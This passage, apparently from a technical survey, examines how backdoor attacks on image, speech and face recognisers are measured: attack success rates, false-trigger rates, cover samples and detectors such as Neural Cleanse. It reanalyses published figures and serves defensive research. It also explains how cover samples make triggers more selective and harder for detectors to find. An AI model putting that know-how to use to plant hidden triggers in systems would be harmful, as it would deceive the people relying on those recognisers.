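Two models also classify different images correctly, so each would be tested on its own subset. That makes it hard to compare a model before and after a defence, especially if the defence reduces accuracy.

A tester who restricts which inputs count in the numerator of a success rate must apply the same restriction to the denominator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues seem not to have done this in their study of backdoors activated by compression. On Tiny ImageNet, they report success rates of 56.38% for AlexNet and 77.64% for ViT, a newer and more accurate design, and suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable. But the compressed models gave the target label to 97.75% and 100% of all pictures, so both backdoors worked almost every time. The reported success rates mostly reflect ordinary accuracy, which was 58.16% for AlexNet and 77.71% for ViT.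 Dividing by the number of correctly classified pictures instead would give about 97% and 99.9%, removing most of the difference in vulnerability.

The results of Corallo and colleagues don't quite fit their own formula either. In two of their tasks, the model gets a picture of a handwritten digit and a second digit as a plain number, and must output their sum or product. In the neuro-symbolic version, a neural network reads the picture and fixed rules do the arithmetic. One attack, FTrojan, failed to plant a backdoor in these tasks, so under the formula it should score close to zero. It scored 19.0% when the target was a product of 0, 10.1% for a sum of 9 and 5.8% for a sum of 13. If all pairs of digits are equally likely, these answers are correct for 19%, 10% and 6% of inputs. The published rates therefore probably include inputs whose correct answer was already the target.

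FTrojan, the failed attack, can still serve as a rough baseline for the others, but subtracting its success rate can hide a real effect. BadNets, which puts a small patch on the picture, scored 9.8% for a sum of 9, no better than FTrojan. The patch may still have worked, because a patch that made the network read the same digit in every picture would also produce a sum of 9 about one time in ten, as the other digit varies. For a sum of 13, BadNets scored 10.1% against FTrojan's 5.8%, which suggests that the patch did control what the network read. Two attacks can have equal rates but succeed on different inputs, which only an input-by-input comparison would show.

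### A model that always gives the same answer

Miah and colleagues also tried to remove their backdoors with adversarial neuron pruning, a defence that switches off neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Before pruning, one of their models, which classifies recordings of ten kinds of object, had a clean accuracy of 67.70%, and the delay trigger worked on 99.89% of triggered recordings. After pruning, clean accuracy was 10.00% and the trigger worked on 100% of triggered recordings. They conclude that the defence completely failed against this trigger.

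A model that gave every input the target label would have exactly these scores. With ten classes of equal size, it would be right on the 10% of untriggered recordings that belong to the target class, and every triggered recording would count as a successful attack even though the trigger had no effect. Pruning may therefore have destroyed the whole classifier, including the backdoor, which is a different failure from leaving the backdoor intact.

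If a pruned model gives every input the target label, its attack success rate is 100% even though the trigger contributes nothing. The right baseline is how often the same pruned model gives the target label to source inputs without the trigger, which in this case is also 100%. Using an intact clean model as the baseline would not correct for this, because a clean model rarely gives source inputs the target label, so both corrections would leave the success rate close to 100%. Keeping only inputs the pruned model classified correctly without the trigger would leave nothing to test, since it gets every input outside the target class wrong.

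Results on a second dataset, with 101 kinds of object, suggest that this was not an isolated case. After pruning, models with three different triggers all had a clean accuracy of exactly 5.59%, with success rates of 100%, 100% and 99.87%. A model with a fourth trigger had a clean accuracy of 9.60% and a success rate of 0%, as one would expect if it always answered with some common class other than the target. Attack success alone would make pruning look like a perfect defence in this case, though Miah and colleagues rightly dismiss it because of the lost accuracy. Counting the labels that each pruned model gives to untriggered recordings would show whether it always gives the same answer.

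## What counts as the trigger firing where it should not?

To test whether a backdoor is restricted to its source class, a tester adds the trigger to photographs of people the attacker did not want it to affect and counts the classifier's mistakes. The resulting rate depends on which mistakes count and whose photographs the tester uses. In the ten-class example, it can range from 5% to 45%.

### Which mistakes count

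The false trigger rate defined so far is narrow because it counts only non-source photographs that get the target label. A broad definition counts every non-source photograph that gets a wrong label, such as a photograph of the accountant labelled as the receptionist.

To compare the narrow and broad rates, suppose the model also labels 60 of each non-source colleague's 1,000 triggered photographs as some third colleague. Across the eight colleagues, 800 photographs get the target label and 480 get another wrong label. The narrow rate is 800 ÷ 8,000 = 10.0%, and the broad rate is (800 + 480) ÷ 8,000 = 16.0%.

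The backdoor may not have caused any of the extra 480 errors, since the glasses also hide part of the face. Ordinary inaccuracy also adds to the broad rate, and on a hard dataset it can account for most of it. The clean model that Miah and colleagues trained on recordings of ten kinds of object had an accuracy of 71.00%, so even a trigger with no effect would have a broad rate of about 29%. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the narrow rate would be about 3%. Both definitions therefore need a clean-model baseline.

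The two definitions should agree more closely when the trigger covers nothing important. Cheng and colleagues put their coloured patches at the side or in the corner of the picture for this reason. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues use triggers that cover only 1% to 5% of the image.

The broad definition is useful because cover samples train the network to avoid every kind of error on them, and the broad rate measures how well that training worked. But a high broad rate doesn't establish that the trigger is firing where it should not, because the rate would be just as high if the glasses only made faces hard to recognise. The figures below use the narrow definition.

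### Which classes count, and how to combine them

| Classes included | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All eight non-source classes | 800 ÷ 8,000 | 10.0% |
| The same eight plus the target class | 1,780 ÷ 9,000 | 19.8% |
| The worst non-source class (the lookalike) | 450 ÷ 1,000 | 45.0% |

The second row wrongly includes the chief executive's 980 correct answers, as happens when a tester uses "all classes except the source". A perfect source-restricted backdoor would then appear to misfire on 980 of 9,000 photographs, or 10.9%. With only three classes (one source, one target and one other), the figure would be 49%. The error can also make a defence look better than it is. If the defence damaged the model so that it no longer recognised the chief executive in glasses, the 19.8% would fall even if the backdoor misfired on colleagues as often as before.

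The 10.0% and 45.0% rates are both correct, but they measure different things. The 10.0% average is the chance that the trigger fires on a randomly chosen photograph of a non-source colleague, and the 45.0% maximum is the highest rate for any one colleague. The other seven of the eight colleagues each have a rate of 5%, so no individual colleague has a rate of 10%.

As with attack success, pooling the images can hide a high rate in a small class. If the test set had only 100 photographs of the lookalike and the trigger misfired on 45 of them, the rate over all images would be 395 ÷ 7,100 = 5.6%. The average of the eight class rates would still be 10.0%, and the maximum would be 45.0%. A tester who has few photographs of the one problematic person will therefore report a better result by pooling the images.

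The maximum is noisy when each class has few test images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested face recognisers on ten pictures of each of 1,283 people. If a source-restricted backdoor had a 5% probability of misfiring on each of these pictures, about 15 people would still show a rate of 30% or more by chance. A maximum is only worth reporting with the number of images it is based on, and ideally after retesting the worst class on fresh images.

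### Covered and uncovered classes

A non-source class is covered if the attacker put cover samples from it into the training data. Coverage matters because a network can fit the cover samples in two ways. It can learn to give the target label only when the administrator wears the glasses, or to give it to anyone wearing them except the colleagues in the cover samples. Distinguishing the two requires testing the glasses on a colleague who never wore them in the training data, since the model should label new photographs of the covered colleagues correctly either way.

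Published attacks are mostly tested on covered classes. Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Miah and colleagues all draw their cover samples from the non-source classes without holding out any class. A low false trigger rate in these experiments shows that the network learned the exceptions and applies them to new images of the same classes, but it isn't evidence that the backdoor depends on the source class.

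Suppose the attacker in the ten-class example had pictures of seven colleagues in the glasses but none of the lookalike. The false-trigger rate would be 350 ÷ 7,000 = 5.0% on the covered classes and 45.0% on the uncovered class. The lookalike's high rate could come from the missing cover samples, his resemblance to the administrator, or both. A tester could separate these explanations by training eight models, each with a different colleague left out of the cover samples, and testing each model on that colleague. If the rates for the other seven also rose well above 5% when they were left out, missing cover samples would be at least part of the reason.

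The amount of coverage also varies. In one of Yang and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, cover samples made up 0.1% of the training set, which is 50 images, or about six for each of the eight non-source classes. An attacker can also use no cover samples, which leaves every non-source class uncovered. Xiang and colleagues found high rates of misfiring for attacks of this kind with a single source class, so a network evidently doesn't restrict the trigger to one class just because all the poisoned images came from it.

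Another easy test is to show the model the trigger pattern by itself, with no face behind it. Chen and colleagues did this with some of their poisoned models, which always gave the target label. This was not a failure, because their backdoors were meant to work on anybody. For a source-restricted backdoor, the same result would be a bad sign, since a picture with no face does not show the administrator.

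### The wrong class and the wrong trigger

The cases so far involve the wrong person wearing the trigger. A backdoor can also fire when the intended person wears something other than the trigger, for example when the administrator wears an ordinary pair of sunglasses.

| | The trigger glasses | Some other sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Attack success | Wrong trigger |
| Non-source colleague | Wrong class | Wrong class and wrong trigger |

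A backdoor can respond only to a specific trigger yet work on inputs from any class. Chen and colleagues wanted anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses to pass as the target, so they had no wrong classes to test. They did want other glasses to have no effect, and they measured this as the attack success rate "with a wrong key", where "key" means the trigger. This is the percentage of inputs with a wrong trigger that get the target label, excluding inputs that truly belong to the target class. They did not apply the 0.85 confidence threshold they used for ordinary successes, which is the cautious choice because low-confidence errors also count. The rate was 0% throughout.

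Wang and colleagues measure the false positive rate with the exact trigger, but their introduction also uses "false positive" for innocent people whose eyeglasses happen to resemble the trigger. The shared term makes the two cases easy to confuse.

Cheng and colleagues, whose attack gives each of four groups of source images its own trigger, report separate rates for images from other classes and for source images with the wrong trigger. They call the second rate "ASR-other", and it covers source images that carry another group's trigger or a combination of triggers. Four triggers can be used alone or combined in 15 ways, so each group has one right trigger and 14 wrong options, made up of three single triggers and 11 combinations. The table shows how often source images got the target label under three ways of training the model.

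| Wrong triggers covered in training | Right trigger | Single wrong trigger | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.80% | 97.86% | 97.88% |
| Single wrong triggers | 94.20% | 18.95% | 73.88% |
| Single wrong triggers, and pairs that include the right one | 91.40% | 14.15% | 0.02% |

The middle row shows why it matters to test combinations of triggers as well as single ones. Training on single wrong triggers cut their firing rate to 18.95%, but combinations, which the model had not seen in training, still fired 73.88% of the time. Testing only single triggers would have made the restriction look much more effective than it was. In the last row the restriction does generalise. The average rate across all 11 combinations is only 0.02%, even though eight of them never appeared in training.

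Averaging can make this attack look better than it is, too. Cheng and colleagues give an average of 3.04% for the 14 wrong triggers in the last row. The 11 combinations add almost nothing to that average, but a single wrong trigger, which is probably the more likely accident, fires about one time in seven.

An incomplete trigger is another kind of wrong trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* describes attacks that need two triggers in the same image. They succeeded on 99.95% of images with both triggers and 1.2% of images with either one missing.

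When a model has several triggers with different targets, the wrong one can fire. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, planted up to 50 clicking sounds in a system that identifies people by voice, each click with its own target speaker. They define "trigger confusion" as the percentage of test samples that the model assigns to the target of a different click. In one test with 50 clicks, it was 0.29% of all test samples, including the roughly 66% on which the right click worked. Among the failures alone, it was about 0.9%, assuming the success rate uses the same samples.

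### Everyday objects

For physical triggers, the wrong trigger is often something that people wear anyway. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes accidental activation as a weakness peculiar to physical backdoors, because real objects are less unusual than digital patterns and similar objects can set off the backdoor. The experiments used sunglasses and a bandana as triggers and measured how often different everyday accessories activated each backdoored model. The bandana backdoors had a high false positive rate. The sunglasses backdoors were much more specific, and only one of the new pairs of sunglasses tested on them had a false positive rate above zero.

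Any such number depends on which objects are tested, and those are hard to choose. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a tester can try the trigger on all of them, but nobody has a list of everything that looks a bit like a bandana. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses photographs of ten volunteers. Its false triggers are variations on the real ones, such as earrings of another shape or a sticker of another size, and objects worn in a similar place, such as a headband instead of a hat. It warns that a higher rate for one trigger does not necessarily mean that trigger is less specific than another, because a representative set of false triggers is so hard to find. Likewise, Chen and colleagues' 0% applies only to the wrong glasses they tried.

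The line between a right trigger and a wrong one is also not always sharp. Chen and colleagues tested a trigger made of random noise blended into the whole picture. In an attack with 115 poisoned images, it worked on 97.43% of test images when the noise made up half of the blend, on 53.74% when it made up a fifth, and on 1.83% when it made up a tenth. An evaluator has to decide whether to count the faintest version as a weak attack or a harmless near miss.

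### Who needs the rate

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed cares about how many misfires will happen in practice, which depends on who wears such glasses and how often. Even a low misfire rate can produce a misfire over enough passes in front of the camera. If each pass is an independent trial, the lookalike in the trigger glasses has a 95% chance of at least one misfire within five passes, and a colleague with a 5% misfire rate reaches the same chance after 59. Real passes aren't independent, since the same face in the same light tends to give the same result. The attacker should also count misfires from similar glasses, and perhaps every wrong label, because an accountant who is locked out may complain whichever name the system gave her. The most useful figure for the attacker is therefore an average weighted by how often each person wears each object, which no test set provides automatically.

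False triggering may help a defender. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, searches for a small pattern that sends clean images from all the other classes to one label. In the ten-class example, the true trigger sends only 19.4% of images from outside the target class to the target label, so the search may well miss it. Another detector, PT-RED, searches for a pattern that works on one source class, so it shouldn't depend on the trigger misfiring on other classes.

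Yang and colleagues tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 models with one source class, trained with and without cover samples. The table shows how often each detector flagged the model and identified the right target.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, no cover samples | Neural Cleanse, cover samples | PT-RED, no cover samples | PT-RED, cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 94% | 48% | 10% | 12% |
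| Chessboard pattern | 70% | 42% | 100% | 90% |
| Single pixel | 78% | 10% | 100% | 84% |
| Blended pattern | 60% | 48% | 90% | 78% |

Cover samples made Neural Cleanse much worse at detecting three of the four triggers. PT-RED lost at most 16 points, though it hardly ever detected the small patch even without cover samples, probably because it searches for a pattern added to the pixels and a patch replaces them. These results fit the idea that Neural Cleanse had been relying on misfires. One remedy is to search every ordered pair of classes, but this takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43. Wang and colleagues extended Neural Cleanse this way, and it detected 41% of ordinary source-specific backdoors on one dataset and 46% on another.

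The claim that a payload is class-specific is the hardest to support. It means that the label depends on the source class, so a high rate on even one non-source class is evidence against it, however low the average. In the example, the administrator's 95% is 85 points above the average for non-source colleagues but only 50 points above the lookalike's rate. The best evidence for the claim would be a low rate on every uncovered class, including those most similar to the source, excluding the target class and counting only the attacker's label. If the lookalike's rate stayed near 45% under that measurement, it would be more accurate to say that the backdoor works on people who look like the administrator.

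## How often do published attacks fire on other classes?

Published attacks fire on anywhere from under 1% to more than half of the triggered images from other classes. Most of this spread depends on whether the attacker used cover samples, and some on what the researchers counted. The experiments below date from 2019 to 2024. They predate newer attacks such as the timing trigger of Miah and colleagues, who reported false trigger rates of 27% to 41% in 2026.

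### Poisoning one class without cover samples

An attacker who wants only the administrator to pass as the chief executive might poison only the administrator's photographs. Tang and colleagues tested whether this is enough to restrict a backdoor to its source class, using GTSRB, a standard dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They added a box-shaped trigger to 200 images of one sign, relabelled them as the target sign, and mixed them into the training data, 0.5% of which was then poisoned. They averaged their results over five runs.

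The trigger worked on 99.6% of source images, but the model also classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target class. The second rate includes the source and target classes, though excluding them makes little difference because there are 43 classes. If the classes were equal in size and the model labelled every target image correctly, the rate for the other 41 classes would be (43 × 54.6% − 99.6% − 100%) ÷ 41, or about 52%. This is only an estimate because the classes differ in size.

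Tang and colleagues then added more poisoned images, either from the same class or from additional source classes. The table shows the share of triggered images from all classes that got the target label.

| Poisoned images | All from one class | 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (two classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (three classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (five classes) |
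| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (ten classes) |

The last column would rise with the number of source classes even for a perfectly restricted backdoor, because more of the test images would belong to those classes. If all classes were the same size, it would rise from 4.7% with one source class to 25.6% with ten, still far below the measured 95.8%. Removing the source and target classes as before leaves about 94.5% for the other 32 classes, so a network that had learned the trigger on ten signs applied it to nearly all the rest. Success on the source classes stayed between 98.6% and 99.7% throughout, so it did not reveal the change.

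The trigger was also tested on random images that belonged to no class. Even the model with 200 poisoned images gave 98.7% of these the target label, compared with roughly 52% of triggered real signs from other classes. So the trigger didn't need the source sign to work. It probably failed on the remaining real signs because of competing evidence for the sign in the picture.

Xiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with automobiles as the source class, trucks as the target and no cover samples. They trained 25 models with a trigger that changed four pixels and another 25 with a faint chessboard pattern over the whole picture. Each model's training set included 1,000 poisoned images. The average success rate was 97.8% for the four-pixel trigger and 97.4% for the chessboard pattern.

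They then measured each of the eight non-source classes separately, which few others have done. For each model, they added the trigger to 1,000 test images from each of these classes and recorded how many the model classified as trucks. This gave 200 rates for each trigger. They published the rates as histograms without an average, so no single figure can be compared with the 54.6% for traffic signs. But they report that, in many of the models, the trigger caused a significant share of images from at least one other class to be classified as the target.

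All 25 models share the same source and target classes, so the 200 rates cover only eight distinct comparisons, each repeated 25 times. They show how much misfiring varies between training runs and between these eight classes, but not how it would vary with a different source class.

### Why similar classes might suffer most

Xiang and colleagues attribute the high rates to some classes containing images that resemble those of the source class. The training data in their experiment contains no triggered ships with the correct label. The network learns to classify an image as a truck when it has both the trigger and the features of an automobile. Ships share some of those features, such as straight edges and large painted surfaces, while frogs share fewer. The trigger should therefore fire more often on ships than on frogs, much as it fires more often on the lookalike than on other colleagues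 in the ten-class example.

This is plausible, but the histograms don't identify the classes, so they don't show whether the trigger misfired more often on ships than on frogs. The trigger might also misfire on a class because it resembles the target, since its images need less change to be classified as the target. This experiment could not distinguish the two explanations because automobiles and trucks look alike. An attack from frogs to trucks would distinguish them better. A high misfire rate for ships would suggest that resemblance to the target matters, while a high rate for other animals would suggest that resemblance to the source does.

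Misfires also caused errors in the detector that Xiang and colleagues were testing. For each ordered pair of classes, the detector searches for the smallest pixel change that moves at least 80% of one class's images into the other. It then names the pair with the smallest change as the attacker's source and target. This works well if a small change is enough only for the source class. If the trigger fires on ships almost as often as on automobiles, a similarly small change will make the classifier label ships as trucks, and the detector may name ships as the source.

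With the chessboard trigger, the detector identified the right source-target pair in 23 of 25 models and the right target in all 25. Whenever it named a wrong source class in either group of models, the true trigger sent more than 88.4% of that class to the target, so some classes that the attacker never poisoned were affected almost as badly as the source. Xiang and colleagues concede that such a backdoor is hard to distinguish from one with several intended source classes.

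In another test, Xiang and colleagues changed the sample of normal class pairs that their detector uses to decide what counts as an unusually small change. The sample normally leaves out the nine most suspicious of the 90 pairs. When they included all 90, detection of the single-source chessboard backdoors fell from 92% to 44%, and detection of those with nine source classes fell from 100% to 52%. Both drops are 48 percentage points, although the attacker had poisoned only one pair in the first case and nine in the second. Collateral damage would explain this, because several unpoisoned pairs would look poisoned too. But a single extreme pair might also be enough to distort the sample, so the evidence is only suggestive.

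### What cover samples change

Xiang and colleagues proposed cover samples to make the attack more "surgical". Tang and colleagues had already tried them on traffic signs. They kept the poisoned images, all from one source class, at 2% of the training data and varied the share of cover samples.

| Cover samples, as a share of training data | Success on the source class | Triggered images from outside the source class that the model misclassified |
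|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

The smallest share of cover samples is about 40 images, or roughly one for each non-source class. Without cover samples, training on 600 to 1,000 poisoned images from one class made the model classify about 60% of all triggered images as the target class. Adding a few dozen of these correctly labelled images seems to have removed most of the misfires, and success on the source class fell by only two or three percentage points.

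The rates with and without cover samples don't measure quite the same thing, though. Without cover samples, Tang and colleagues counted images from every class that got the target label. With cover samples, they counted images from outside the source class that the model "misclassified", which taken literally includes any wrong label. This can't explain a fall from 60% to 12%, but it matters for the lowest rates. The model with 1% cover samples got 3.5% of ordinary test images wrong. If it made the same ordinary errors on triggered images, the trigger would account for only about 1.2 points of the 4.7%. Cover samples have little effect on ordinary errors, which could be why the rate stops falling at a cover share of about 0.6%. If Tang and colleagues counted only target labels, most of the 4.7% would be misfires.

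The number of classes that supplied the cover samples also matters. When Tang and colleagues tested detectors, they took all the cover samples from two classes, which left 39 non-source classes uncovered. If the models behind the 4.7% were built the same way, the low rate would be good evidence that the restriction extends to uncovered classes, but Tang and colleagues don't specify how many cover classes they used for those models.

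If Neural Cleanse fails to detect a backdoor, that is weak, indirect evidence that the backdoor is selective. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that works on every class. Tang and colleagues ran it on 1,376 models with two cover classes each, and it flagged the true target class in 6.5% of them, hardly more often than it flagged the normal classes (5.4%). This suggests that the trigger no longer worked on most classes. But Neural Cleanse also missed most of the single-source backdoors of Xiang and colleagues, which had no cover samples and misfired often. With its standard settings, it found 36% of the four-pixel backdoors and 16% of the chessboard ones.

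By 2022, cover samples were the normal way to build a source-restricted backdoor, and Wang and colleagues compared trigger designs in *CASSOCK*. Their baseline puts the same trigger on poisoned and cover samples. One variant makes the trigger's transparency differ between the two, another builds the trigger from features of the target class, and a third does both. In each run, they poisoned 5% of the images from one source class and used 5% of the images from non-source classes as cover samples. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate, then the false trigger rate, averaged over six runs.

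| Dataset | Baseline | Transparency | Target features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.18%, 5.6% | 99.12%, 0.7% | 96.41%, 3.8% | 97.26%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.84%, 13.7% | 95.28%, 1.5% | 93.46%, 2.7% | 96.33%, 1.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.44%, 15.1% | 95.92%, 2.3% | 94.58%, 3.5% | 96.21%, 1.9% |

All three variants misfire less than the baseline on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, changing the transparency cuts the false trigger rate from 13.7% to 1.5%, and the remaining 1.5% may all be classification error unrelated to the trigger. That model misclassifies 13.65% of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 1.5% of images from other classes would get the target label without any trigger.

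The same reasoning gives a different answer for traffic signs. The model mislabels 3.5% of ordinary images and there are 42 possible wrong labels, so ordinary confusion should contribute less than 0.1 percentage points, and nearly all of the 2.3% is probably due to the trigger. Both estimates assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, because Wang and colleagues report only the accuracy of their clean models, not how often those models give triggered images the target label.

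### Which images did the researchers test?

Wang and colleagues tested with 2,000 triggered source images but don't explain where they got so many. Each model has one source class, and CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class. The traffic-sign test set averages only 294 per class.

The evaluation may have used some images more than once, for instance with small random changes. Exact repeats would leave the expected rates the same but make them less certain than 2,000 images would suggest. The evaluation may also have pooled the images from all six runs. A more serious possibility is that it tested the models on training images. The network would already have seen most of those pictures without the trigger and with the correct label, so it might recognise them more confidently than new ones and resist the trigger better. Both published rates would then be too low. The comparison between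 the baseline and the variants is more reliable than the rates, because any such problem presumably affected all four attacks.

Pooling the non-source classes can also hide differences between them. If the pooled images were spread evenly over the eight non-source classes in CIFAR-10, a false trigger rate of 13.7% could mean that the trigger fires on 13.7% of the images in every class. It could also mean that the trigger fires on every image in one class and on 1.4% of the images in the other seven. The results of Xiang and colleagues make uneven rates plausible, although their models had no cover samples.

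In *LOTUS*, Cheng and colleagues tested one pair of source and target classes on each of four datasets. It is unclear whether the "other" classes include the target class. The last column of the table below shows what the false trigger rate would be if the target class was included, assuming all classes are equal in size and the model labels every target image correctly.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Success on the source class | Reported rate on other classes | False trigger rate if the reported rate includes the target class |
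|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 92.33% | 19.67% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.80% | 14.37% | 3.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet (objects and animals) | 20 | 93.52% | 12.22% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals) | 100 | 92.00% | 11.23% | 10.3% |

The reported rates fall steadily as the number of classes rises, as one would expect if they included the target class. Inputs from that class, which the model correctly labels as the target, would make up a seventh of the pool with eight classes but only a ninety-ninth with 100. Four datasets could easily fall into this order by chance or for some other reason, so the pattern doesn't prove that the target class was included. The documentation for Cheng and colleagues' code doesn't resolve the question either, because the results file it describes covers combinations of triggers and groups within the source class.

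The answer would change which backdoor looks most selective, because CIFAR-100 has the lowest reported rate but would have the highest false trigger rate. The CelebA figure of 6.3% is probably too low, because that model is only 79% accurate and would misclassify many target images. Using each model's actual accuracy raises the CelebA figure to about 9.7%, which is still below CIFAR-100's.

### Does a successful attack misfire less?

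Some of the lowest published false-triggering rates come from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*. Their paper is mainly about disguising poisoned images so that a person checking the training data won't notice them. In a side experiment, they planted a source-restricted backdoor in a face recogniser, with sunglasses as the trigger, one source person and 50 poisoned images, and varied only the number of cover samples.

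| Cover samples | Success on the source person | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.8% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.7% |

The attack with the lowest false trigger rate was also the least successful. With 50 cover samples, the sunglasses trigger hardly ever worked on people outside the source class, but it also failed about a quarter of the time on people in it. Using ten cover samples instead, which most attackers would probably prefer, raised success by 21.4 percentage points and false triggering by only 1.1.

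These percentages may come from few pictures. Wang, Ma and colleagues don't name the face dataset for this experiment, but the one they use elsewhere in the paper has 60 people and 1,202 test pictures, or about 20 per person. If they used it here too, the false trigger rates correspond to roughly 7 to 20 misfires among 1,160 pictures of non-source people. The source person would have only about 20 pictures. A single run on 20 pictures can't produce a rate of 97.2%, so that figure would have to be an average over several runs.

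The reported rates appear to leave out the target person. By the same numbers, that person's correct answers alone would make up about 1.7% of the pool, which is higher than three of the four rates.

In the row with ten cover samples, the overall rate was only 1.7%. Ten pictures can show at most ten people, so at least 48 of the 58 non-source people would have had no cover sample. If the dataset is the one used elsewhere, this is better evidence than most that a restriction can extend to people whom the network never saw wearing the trigger. But there was no run without cover samples, so the ten pictures may have taught the network to restrict the backdoor, or this recogniser may have been unlikely to misfire anyway.

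In *CASSOCK*, Wang and colleagues also compared attacks that use sunglasses as the trigger on a face recogniser. They report a false trigger rate of 0% for both the baseline and the transparency variant, with the baseline working on 48.7% of source images and the variant on 86.1%. Comparing success at the same false trigger rate is a good approach, because otherwise an attack can look better on one measure by doing worse on the other. They don't explain how they brought both rates to 0%, or how many non-source faces they tested.

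Their other experiments each change one part of the set-up. The table shows the general direction in which the two rates move across the baseline and the three variants.

| Change | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| More poisoned samples | Rises | Rises |
| More cover samples | Falls | Falls |
| More source classes | Rises | Rises |
| More backdoors in the same model | Falls | Rises |
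| A larger network | Rises slightly | Falls |

An attacker can raise the success rate by adding poisoned samples, which makes the backdoor misfire more, or by using a larger network, which makes it misfire less. A higher success rate therefore doesn't indicate whether the backdoor has become more or less selective.

Published attacks with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they fire on other classes. On CIFAR-10, the *CASSOCK* baseline and the variant built from target features succeed 92.84% and 93.46% of the time, but the baseline misfires five times as often. The difference is even greater between datasets. A traffic-sign backdoor without cover samples succeeded on 99.6% of source images but also misfired on about half of the images from other classes, while the best digit backdoor succeeded on 99.12% and misfired on 0.7%.

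### How low is low enough?

Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a backdoor source-specific. Tang and colleagues used the term for a model that misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from outside the source class. Cheng and colleagues treat any rate below 20% as "a high level of label specificity", including their own 14.37% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 13.7% for their baseline on the same dataset, but present it as a weakness that their own attacks correct. Wang, Ma and colleagues describe 1.7% as sufficiently low.

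None of them derives a limit from how the attacker would use the backdoor, such as how many colleagues could try on the glasses before somebody noticed. Even with an agreed limit, we couldn't reliably tell which of these attacks pass, because the 12.1% may include wrong labels other than the target and the 14.37% may include correct answers. Both published rates exceed a 10% limit, for example, but if the second rate turned out to include the target class, the attack would pass easily once those correct answers were removed.

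## Can overall clean accuracy hide harm to particular classes?

The attacker also needs the face recogniser to identify the administrator correctly without the glasses. Papers usually check this with clean accuracy over all classes, which barely moves if only one class suffers. Suppose a test set has *K* classes of equal size. If accuracy falls by *d* points in one class and stays the same in the others, then:

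fall in overall accuracy = *d* ÷ *K*

A 20-point loss on the administrator lowers overall accuracy by 2 points among ten people and by 0.02 points among a thousand.

By the same formula, if no class improved, no single class can have lost more than *K* times the overall fall in accuracy. Miah and colleagues describe falls of 1 to 3 points as negligible on their dataset with 101 kinds of object. If those classes were equal in size, a model could completely stop recognising three of them and still lose less than 3 points overall. That probably didn't happen, but overall accuracy can't rule it out.

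### Why the source classes are exposed

In the earlier baseline example, poisoning also made the network more likely to mistake the administrator for the chief executive without the glasses.

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) measured clean accuracy separately for the source class and the other classes on CIFAR-10. The attack added a small patch to source-class images and relabelled them as another class, such as airplanes as birds. As the number of poisoned images rose from zero to the number of clean images in the source class, accuracy on clean source images fell markedly, while accuracy on the other classes stayed largely constant.

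Overall accuracy gave little sign of such harm. In a larger experiment from the same paper, overall accuracy was 92.4% when 20% of the airplanes were poisoned and 93.1% when all the training data was clean. If airplanes accounted for the whole difference, accuracy on them fell by 7 percentage points.

Attacks that relabel images without adding a trigger produce the same pattern. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) studied models trained jointly by many participants, some of whom relabel one class (the source) as another (the target). Accuracy on the source class fell by more than 6% in most cases. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the other classes, excluding the target, changed by at most 0.34%.

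*Federated Art Chase* (2026) gives enough detail to check the dilution formula. Its test set works out at 5,000 images, 500 of them circles. When attackers relabelled 31 training circles as donuts, the model called 0.60% of the test circles donuts. When they relabelled 888, or 64.3% of the training circles, that share rose to 12.60%, an increase of 60 images. Overall accuracy fell from 97.64% to 96.48%, meaning 58 fewer images were classified correctly, so mistaking circles for donuts accounts for nearly all of the fall.

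### Recall and precision for the target class

The target class needs two measures, recall and precision. Recall, or accuracy on that class, is the share of photographs of the chief executive that the model labels "chief executive". Precision is the share of photographs labelled "chief executive" that show the chief executive. Photographs of the administrator that the model mislabels "chief executive" can lower precision without affecting recall.

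Suppose more poisoned training data made the model confuse the two people more often than in the earlier example. The invented counts below are for 1,000 untriggered photographs of each of ten people.

| Photographs labelled "chief executive" | Clean model | Heavily poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Of the chief executive | 960 | 960 |
| Of the administrator | 20 | 200 |
| Of the other eight people | 20 | 20 |
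| Recall | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Precision | 96.0% | 81.4% |

If nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points. But nearly one in five people the system admits as the chief executive would be someone else, even though nobody is wearing the trigger.

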